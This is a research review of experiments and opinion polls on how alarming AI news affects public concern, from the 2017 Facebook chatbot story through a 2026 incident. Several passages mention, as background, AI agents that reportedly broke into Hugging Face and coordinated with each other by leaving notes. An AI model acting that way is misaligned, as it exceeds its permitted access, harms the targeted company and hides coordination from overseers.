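Alarming headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. The effect was small, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and less certain on the ten-point scale. Participants in Study 3 still rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm.

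Only one result in the table fits the distraction claim. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The drop did not recur in Study 3. The unadjusted p-value there (0.45) implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so the data are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This is good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual readers, at least right after reading.

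However, the critics' claim is partly about institutions, and these ratings can't settle that part. A participant can rate every risk highly, but a parliament or a research funder has to choose which risks to prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For policy, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. But it might have grown faster without that talk. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on readers because researchers can't randomly assign which parliaments hear about extinction.

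The headlines were also about extinction in general. Readers might respond differently to a story about chatbots with a secret language, which claims that something specific has already happened.

### Frightening sentences and pictures

An earlier experiment used much less text but added pictures. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. Participants also saw either no pictures or one of three sets: the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, friendly household robots, or Skynet and Ultron, two murderous AIs from films.

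The researchers then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding it and banning it. Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.55 after both, 2.50 after neither and 2.41 after the frightening one. Only the gap between the hopeful and the frightening sentence was statistically significant, at 0.17 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who had read the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who had read the frightening one about 55 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect.

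Pictures alone made no clear difference, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the frightening one. Comparing the highest and lowest averages exaggerates the gap, because chance helps produce extremes, and each of the 16 combinations had only about 120 participants. Still, the extremes were the pairs one would expect. Some 2017 stories about Facebook's chatbots similarly paired alarming text with a menacing robot face or a mention of Skynet.

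Everyone in this experiment, including those who read neither sentence, first read a definition of AI that mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves". Having that idea already in mind may have reduced how much the sentences changed readers' beliefs.

Bingaman and colleagues suggest that frames may work better when they name specific risks to individuals. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, report something similar from tests of their own messages. They say concern rises when people hear about risks to jobs, relationships and mental health, while campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. But they wanted people to act, and a reader can come to think a disaster is more likely without doing anything about it.

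### Describing AI as if it were a person

Critics of the coverage of the Hugging Face attack said humanlike words such as "rogue" mislead readers and shift blame away from the companies. From January to May 2026, before the attack, Hou, Hao and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether such wording changes opinions (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026).

In one experiment, American participants read seven or eight pages of articles explaining either large language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. The researchers had edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other replaced this phrase with "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered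 questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much each group's answers changed.

For some questions, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for a harm. In one example, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and the customer arrives to find the place closed. Other questions covered whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace workers, whether safety tests work and whether AI is good for society.

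Humanlike wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Across both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect, including all three on responsibility and the one on losing control. The other, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The evidence from the texts about language models alone was weaker. It still favoured no effect on how much people blamed developers, but was inconclusive on how much they blamed the AI itself and on loss of control.

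This comes closest to testing the critics' claim about blame, and it gives that claim no support. It is still not a very close test, because the articles explained how a technology works and none described a system that had broken into a company. Someone who reads that agents "went rogue" may well judge OpenAI differently from someone who reads that OpenAI failed to keep its agents apart. None of the experiments described here used news of an actual AI incident, so the effect of those two headlines on blame is still unknown.

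A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they took a much darker view of AI's effect on society, and the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, where the data fit a change about 37 times better. Surprisingly, given the packet's subject, the result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI. This is possibly because the researchers asked different questions about control before and after, so the answers may not be strictly comparable.

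For this group, the researchers compared participants' answers only with their own earlier answers, which loses the main advantage of random assignment. Someone who answers a question about AI, reads pages of warnings and then sees the same question again can guess what the researchers expect. The group also used somewhat more humanlike language when writing about a chatbot afterwards. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor they report (2.67) would normally count as weak.

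Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's content may matter more than its style. If that is also true of news, the false claim that Facebook's researchers had panicked and shut down the chatbots probably alarmed readers more than any verb that made the chatbots sound alive.

### After the correction

People often keep using a claim after it has been shown to be false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers still mentioned the paint or the gas when they explained the fire. The correction worked better when it also gave another cause for the fire.

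Corrections can also change what people believe without changing how they feel. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 American election campaign. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but did not change their opinion of him.

The improvement may not last. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings on fake news stories helped briefly, but that readers' political bias returned with time. Repetition is also a problem, because people tend to think a statement is more likely to be true if they have seen it before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* examined whether a warning beforehand weakens this tendency, but many of the studies it reviewed had not recorded whether they gave one. Corrections of the Facebook story usually had to repeat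 it, sometimes in the headline.

A warning can also reduce trust in accurate information. In an experiment reported in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, participants who saw a banner about the reputation of sources above a page of search results rated the accurate results at 2.47 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.72 among those who saw no banner. Google's own banner, which said only that results were changing quickly, had no such effect.

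None of these studies used a story about AI, so they can only suggest how a correction affected someone who had read in 2017 that Facebook shut down an AI for inventing a language. The reader would probably come to accept that nobody had panicked. But if the correction said only that there had been no emergency shutdown, the reader would still need a reason why the experiment changed, and the frightening one would be the easiest to recall. A correction should have worked better if it explained that the researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, and so trained them to keep to English. Several of the 2017 corrections did explain this.

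The reader might well remain generally uneasy about AI after reading either version, just as people kept their opinions of Trump after reading the fact-checks. That would not be irrational, since the correction concerns one experiment with imaginary hats and balls and is little evidence about later systems.

### The cry-wolf argument

The other worry about false alarms is that people will ignore a true one. For AI, the argument is that anyone who laughed off the chatbots of 2017 and the Moltbook screenshots would also have dismissed the reports of July 2026. For this to happen, people must notice that the earlier alarms were false and remember it. They must also put the new warning in the same category as the old ones, even if it comes from investigators and the old ones came from tabloids. Finally, their doubts must be strong enough to change what they believe or do.

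Weather researchers have studied this more than anyone, because forecasters often warn of weather that doesn't arrive. A high rate of false alarms can be sensible. Suppose salting a town's roads costs $1,000 and leaving them icy costs $6,000. Salting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. An adviser who recommends salting when the chance of ice is one in five is giving good advice, even though it will look wrong four times out of five.

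LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested how false alarms affect people's decisions. Over a series of simulated nights, participants saw a temperature forecast and a recommendation from a decision aid, then chose whether to salt the roads. The researchers varied how often the aid recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. People made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

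Evidence from real warnings is mixed, and it is weaker on cause and effect because it comes from surveys and casualty records rather than randomized experiments. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed people soon after severe weather in their area. The odds that people had protected themselves fell by about 2% for each percentage-point increase in the official false-alarm rate. The researchers urge caution about this result. They also cite an analysis of casualty records in which high false-alarm rates raised the likelihood of deaths and injuries by 29–40%.

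In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto report four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The official share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether its residents took action. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act.

Both surveys cast doubt on the idea that people keep track of how often alarms are false. Residents in the southeastern surveys estimated on average that 39% of alarms were false. The true figure for their counties was about 87%, and their estimates were unrelated to the local record. In the study by Trainor and colleagues, nearly two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two out of ten. Yet the actual rate predicted their behaviour, while their own estimate did not. People may learn to ignore sirens without working out how often they are wrong, or the counties may differ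 in some other way that affects behaviour.

Research on other hazards is no more consistent. In the experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers ignored audible hazard warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable, and earlier simulator studies had conflicting results on whether false alarms reduce compliance. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* accepts that repeated false alarms can wear down the public's response to volcano warnings, but points out that failing to warn can do more harm. No eruption followed the evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière in 1976 and 1977, but people later judged the evacuation justified. The failure to warn before the 2014 eruption of Mount Ontake in Japan brought lasting criticism.

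Weather warnings are forecasts, and a forecast can be reasonable even if nothing happens. The Facebook story was a false report of something that had already happened, so a reader who learned it was false had more reason to distrust the outlet than a resident has to distrust a forecaster after a false alarm. Qin also cites evidence that stating a forecast's uncertainty preserves trust better than reducing the number of false alarms does, but headlines about AI plots rarely gave a probability.

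### The opposite prediction

Repeated alarms might instead leave people permanently more worried. Familiar claims feel truer, and people tend to overestimate the likelihood of events they can easily picture. A reader who has seen "secret AI language" in headlines every few years may have forgotten each correction but still remember the image.

The tornado surveys contain a little evidence on this. On a five-point scale, respondents reported that their fear was 1.18 points lower after a false alarm than during a warning, and their anxiety 1.11 points lower, while relief was 1.63 points higher. This suggests that people calm down when a danger passes, but it doesn't show that they return to where they started, because Lim and colleagues did not compare them with people who had never had a warning. A tornado warning also expires, and residents can look outside, but the public has no comparable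 way to learn that AI systems are not conspiring.

Both predictions could be true of the same person, who might dismiss the next story about plotting bots as another hoax while growing steadily more uneasy about AI as a whole. A study would therefore have to measure belief in the particular warning separately from general worry about AI.

None of the studies described here tested either prediction on AI. Cotra at first suspected that reports of OpenAI's agents "leaving notes" for each other were garbled. Her reaction is consistent with a cry-wolf effect, but she is one unusually well-informed reader. An experimenter could show one group three AI scares and their corrections, show another group three corrected stories about something else, and then give both the findings on the Hugging Face attack. It would support the cry-wolf argument if the first group believed in the attack less than the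 second, and the opposite argument if the first group worried more about AI and still did a month later.

### One session with attentive readers

Each of the AI framing experiments had people read something once and questioned them in the same session. The results overstate the effect of a headline if a shift of a quarter of a point fades by the next morning, but understate it if small shifts accumulate over years of headlines. Hou and colleagues raise the possibility of accumulation for humanlike language, which readers encounter constantly.

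The participants also paid far more attention than most news readers do. In the experiment on humanlike language, they earned $16.50, took 38 minutes on average, and had to answer at least seven of nine reading questions correctly to be included. Of the 200 people who read the humanlike articles about language models, 25 failed this test, compared with 38 of the 200 who read the plain version. Excluding people after they have read the text can undo some of the balance created by random assignment, because those who failed on one version may differ from those who failed on the other. The test also excluded people who read only a headline and come away believing that Facebook had to shut down an AI.

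Experimenters can't find people who have never heard an alarming story about AI. When Hoes and Gilardi ran their studies in 2024, ChatGPT had been in the news for more than a year, and the control group had been exposed to that coverage too. The difference between the groups therefore measures the effect of five more headlines on people who had already seen many.

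## Opinion surveys before and after the episodes

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center (2026). This was the largest jump in Pew's series, and none of the main episodes about secret coordination happened that year, although it was the first full year in which people could use ChatGPT. The share hardly moved in 2026, the year of Moltbook, and was still 52% in June.

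To detect the effect of an episode, a pollster has to ask the same question shortly before and after it. Pollsters seldom know when a story will break, so researchers have to use whichever surveys happen to have been taken before and after it.

### Questions asked more than once

A change in question wording can shift survey answers more than a year of news. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys based on random samples. Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, and in each survey only 9% of respondents chose the positive one. Quinnipiac University made people choose between more good and more harm, and 34% chose good. Reading Quinnipiac's 34% from March 2026 and Pew's 9% from June as one series would wrongly suggest that enthusiasm had fallen sharply in three months.

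The survey question closest to the alarming headlines comes from the polling company YouGov. In April 2023, it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023), and that November it asked another 1,989 people the same question. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 with the same wording. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares liberals and conservatives in 2023 and September 2026.

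The word "concerned" is ambiguous here, because people may use it for an outcome they think likely or for one they think unlikely but terrible. The order of the questions seems to matter less. In the first poll, an earlier question had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have primed people to worry, but YouGov ran a modified version later that April and got much the same result.

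Two survey series on harm from AI cover the summer of 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, includes a question on whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The university asked it again in September, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives the change since April 2025. Reuters and Ipsos ask whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society, and the Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports their September results.

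Other surveys cover longer periods. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports how many people have confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Research!America (2026) has asked since 2020 whether AI offers "tremendous potential" or presents "significant risks". YouGov (2023) has asked people in Britain since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction.

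| Answer counted | Pollster or report | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (US) | Pew Research Center | 2021: 37%; 2022: 38%; 2023: 52%; 2024: 51%; 2025: 50%; June 2026: 52% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (US) | YouGov; MarketingProfs for 2024 | April 2023: 46%; November 2023: 43%; November–December 2024: 36% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals / conservatives (US) | YouGov | 2023: 42% / 45%; September 2026: 61% / 44% |
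| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (US) | Quinnipiac University | April 2025: 44%; March 2026: 55%; September 2026: 53% |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (US) | Reuters/Ipsos | March–July 2026: below 39%; August: 36%; September: 39% |
| Confidence in AI to act in the public interest (US) | Rutgers University | Late 2024: about 46%; August 2026: 46% |
| AI presents significant risks (US) | Research!America | 2020: about 33%; 2026: 49% |
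| AI among the likeliest causes of human extinction (Britain) | YouGov | 2016: 5%; 2023: a rise of 10 points |

Pew worded its question slightly differently in 2021, when it referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but it treats the results as one trend.

Worry about extinction fell by seven points between November 2023 and late 2024, more than chance would normally produce in samples of that size. Stories about AI catastrophe continued to appear during that year, so the drop is some evidence that not every alarming story leaves the public permanently more frightened, although two surveys can differ for many other reasons.

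### 2017: almost nothing to compare

Measuring the effect of the story about Facebook's chatbots would have required the same survey on AI in July and August 2017, but none of the series above has waves that close together in that year. Most of them began years later. Our World in Data says long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. The two American series it recommends cover workers' fear of automation and whether robots will surpass human intelligence, so neither is closely related to the claim that machines were talking in secret.

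The British question on extinction is the only one here that covers the period. The share naming robots or AI was 5% in 2016, and YouGov wrote in 2023 that concern had "suddenly increased after six years of tracking". That wording implies there was no comparable jump after the Facebook story, even though British tabloids had been among the most alarmist. Any effect on this measure was either small or had gone by the next wave. But each person could list only three causes, so a reader could have become more nervous about chatbots in August 2017 and still left AI off the list in favour of causes such as nuclear war.

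### Moltbook: the nearest waves are months apart

The alarm over Moltbook came in late January and early February 2026. Pew's nearest readings are 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Pew surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026. If the 2025 sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is about 2.3 points, so the two-point rise could easily be chance.

Quinnipiac's harm question shows a much larger change, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Sampling error can't explain an 11-point rise. The second survey took place about seven weeks after the Moltbook headlines, but the first was more than nine months before them. The university's March release emphasised work and education, and seven in ten respondents expected AI to cut jobs. Over the same period, the share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74% (Quinnipiac University, 2026).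 The share who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI did not rise, going from 47% to 45%.

It is unclear why Quinnipiac found a large rise and Pew almost none. The two series don't cover exactly the same months. Pew also let people say they were equally concerned and excited, an option Quinnipiac didn't offer. Pew's results may therefore miss some of the change, because a person who went from mildly hopeful to mildly worried could give that answer both times.

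Gallup (2026) surveyed Americans for Bentley University in May and found that attitudes toward AI had become less favorable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%. This is consistent with the Quinnipiac result, but it suggests worry about employment at least as much as worry about AI systems secretly coordinating.

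In March 2026, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about "a technology", rather than AI, causing the end of the human race, and 41% said they were very or somewhat concerned. This is close to earlier results for AI and gives no sign of a sharp rise in concern after Moltbook, but the different wording rules out an exact comparison.

Polls on the pace of AI show how misleading such comparisons can be. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) cites a Fox News poll from January in which 59% of voters said AI was moving too quickly. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that 71% said "too fast" in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives a figure of 64% from a late September poll by the Associated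 Press and the research organisation NORC. The three polls put different questions to different samples, so their results do not form a single series. Treating them as one would suggest that alarm rose by 12 points after Moltbook and fell by 7 after AI agents had broken into a real company.

### The Hugging Face attack: a three-point rise

Reuters and Ipsos ran polls much closer to the July 2026 attack. The share saying AI was having a negative impact on society was 36% in August and 39% in the four-day poll that ended on 20 September. The Straits Times, printing the Reuters report, described the September figure as the highest since the polls began asking the question in March.

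The September poll had 1,277 respondents. Suppose the August poll had the same number and both were simple random samples, in which every adult has an equal chance of selection. The margin of error on the change is then:

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038

The two fractions measure the chance variation in each wave. The 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to cover the true change 95% of the time if the surveys were repeated many times. The margin is 3.8 points either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly seven. If opinion had not changed, chance would still produce a gap of three points or more in about 12% of such comparisons.

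The uncertainty is somewhat larger in practice, because pollsters weight respondents to match the population and round the published percentages. Even with simple random samples, each wave would need about 2,000 people for a three-point rise to be statistically significant. The description "highest since March" adds little, because if Reuters and Ipsos had asked the question monthly and opinion had stayed constant, the last of seven readings would have been the highest one time in seven by chance.

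A rise of three points is still the best single estimate from these two polls. Quinnipiac's harm question gives less reason to believe there was a rise. The figure was 55% in March and 53% in September, which Quinnipiac called "little changed". If the September poll had 1,397 respondents, as the March poll did, the margin of error on that change would be about 3.7 points. A rise of one or two points since March would fit these data, but a rise of five would not.

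The two results are compatible. Half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents called AI's impact neither positive nor negative, whereas only 13% of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. Some people who moved from "not sure" to "negative" in the Reuters/Ipsos poll might already have answered "more harm" in Quinnipiac's. The polls also covered different subjects, and someone can conclude from a hacking story that AI is bad for society but still expect it to help with their own paperwork. Quinnipiac's comparison starts in March, so opinion could have improved by August and then worsened again.

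Rutgers University's August survey found that overall confidence in AI was about the same as in late 2024. However, YouGov published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* after a poll of 18–21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain the same month. Concern therefore likely rose somewhat that September, though probably modestly in the United States.

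### Too many events at once

Even a large, certain rise in September would not show that stories about coordinating agents had caused it, because several other stories about AI broke in the same few weeks.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September with his warning about extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, then called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. The Straits Times also mentions neighbours' anger over data centre noise before the November elections. Most of the September polls followed within days. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) both describe one that Politico commissioned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers another that CBS News and YouGov ran.

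| Dates in 2026 | News | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
| August | METR's findings (26th) and Patel's essay on "agent civilizations" (29th) | Reuters/Ipsos: 36% see a negative impact on society |
| Early September | Anthropic researcher's resignation | |
| 12 September | Amodei's call for a slowdown | |
| 13–15 September | | Politico: 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity |
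| 16–18 September | | CBS News/YouGov: most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people |
| 17–20 September | | Reuters/Ipsos: 39% see a negative impact on society |
| 24–28 September | | AP-NORC: 64% say AI is developing too fast |
| 30 September | | Quinnipiac publishes: 73% concerned about human survival |

The Politico, CBS News and AP-NORC figures each come from a single point in time, so they show how worried people were, but not whether that changed. The same is true of the latest survey in the comparison Roser published on 16 November. In that survey, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and the Washington Post on 9–13 October, 17% of respondents called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

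Some of these events also shared causes. The attack may have frightened the public directly, or it may have helped persuade executives to call for a slowdown, which then frightened the public. In the second case, the attack would still have affected public opinion, but the wording of the articles about the agents would have had little to do with it.

Worry about jobs is another rival explanation. In Britain, 54% of adults were worried about employment in July 2026, 13 points more than a year before, according to Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*. One in three adults, and nearly half of those under 50, thought AI could put their own job at risk. People with this worry would report concern in a general survey about AI even if they had never heard of Hugging Face.

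Political divisions also make the effect of coverage harder to judge. YouGov found that liberals' concern about extinction rose by 19 points between 2023 and September 2026, while conservatives' stayed almost level. Rutgers found that confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, leaving the national average unchanged. Both parties had access to news of the same incidents. President Trump, a Republican, supports fast development of AI, and people's views of him may have shaped their views of the technology. Partisans can also interpret the same story differently, so the split doesn't rule out an effect of coverage.

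None of the surveys discussed here gives a figure for how many people had heard of the attack itself or of Moltbook, so a small national change is hard to interpret. The closest measure comes from Reuters and Ipsos, who found that 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If 30% of people had heard about the agents and their share of negative answers rose by 10 points, while other people's answers stayed the same, the national figure would rise by 3 points. It would rise by the same amount if everyone had heard about the agents and each group's answers had changed only slightly.

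Comparing people who had heard of an episode with people who hadn't would not show whether it changed their views, because the two groups probably differed beforehand. In a late 2024 survey, 36% of all respondents were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI.

A better method is to compare people interviewed just before a story breaks with people interviewed just after, using a survey that was already under way. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey that nearly allowed this comparison. It ran from 16 June to 19 July, and the attack happened during its last nine days. But METR's account of the coordination appeared more than five weeks after the survey closed, so the survey couldn't measure reactions to the most dramatic coverage.

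### People or autonomous agents

Quinnipiac introduced its September poll results with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", but 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

Most respondents to the CBS News poll worried about AI models acting on their own, but more worried about someone using AI to do harm, the same order as in the Quinnipiac poll. The Quinnipiac figure of 33% understates the fear of AI acting on its own, because respondents who had both fears had to pick one.

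Neither poll distinguished between a single malfunctioning agent and a group of agents working together. Someone who chose "autonomous AI agents" may have been thinking of the attack on Hugging Face, a self-driving car or a film. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, brought up *The Terminator* and said that "people relate to that", but his own first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

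The American results on extinction resemble those from other countries. Politico's pollsters questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Britain, Germany and France. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) ("They want to slow the development of AI"). On average, 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with 17% in the United States.

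Survey answers about AI risk depend heavily on the question. YouGov found that 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Yet earlier, in 2023, only a small minority of Britons had put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. A person can hold both views, taking the danger from AI seriously while thinking something else is more likely to cause extinction first.

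Figures for the most extreme answers may be especially unreliable. Roser leaves out surveys from online panels that anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas Pew found 3% with a random sample. If Politico's online sample had similar problems, some of the 17% who called humanity's destruction almost certain may have answered carelessly. The broader finding is better supported, since Quinnipiac's September poll also found that 38% were very concerned about AI threatening human survival.

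### Worry, priority, trust and rules

People who worry about AI may not consider it a top political priority. Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June, before the attack. In the survey, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and only 2% gave both answers. Jain takes this to mean that almost nobody is very concerned. It could also mean that people rank issues by what affects them this year, or that many answers about extinction express general unease rather than a considered forecast.

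Local costs may matter more to voters than rogue AI. In a poll that RealClearPolling reported in February, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, ahead of blackouts (24%) and job losses (21%). Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes opposition to data centres as even more overwhelming than fear of extinction, and as a separate source of hostility to AI. Pollsters who ask only whether AI is good or bad will count both kinds of hostility together.

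In Quinnipiac's September survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Landymore reports that only 26% in the Politico poll thought those leaders' warnings about extinction were a marketing stunt. Unless the two samples differed enormously, many people distrust the executives and still take the danger seriously. This makes it less plausible that the warnings win the companies much goodwill, but fear could still help large firms by leading to costly regulation, as Luccioni and LaCroix argue.

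Support for regulation was high both before and after the attack. In August, Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, even as the parties' confidence in AI moved in opposite directions. In September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

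Support for a pause in AI development depends on the answers a survey offers. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate answer, 47% chose it and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Many people who support a pause in one survey would probably settle for a slowdown in another.

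Americans have little faith in politicians on AI. About four in ten told AP-NORC that they trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans on the issue. In Fox News polls, the share of respondents confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly was 39% in 2023 and 36% in January 2026.
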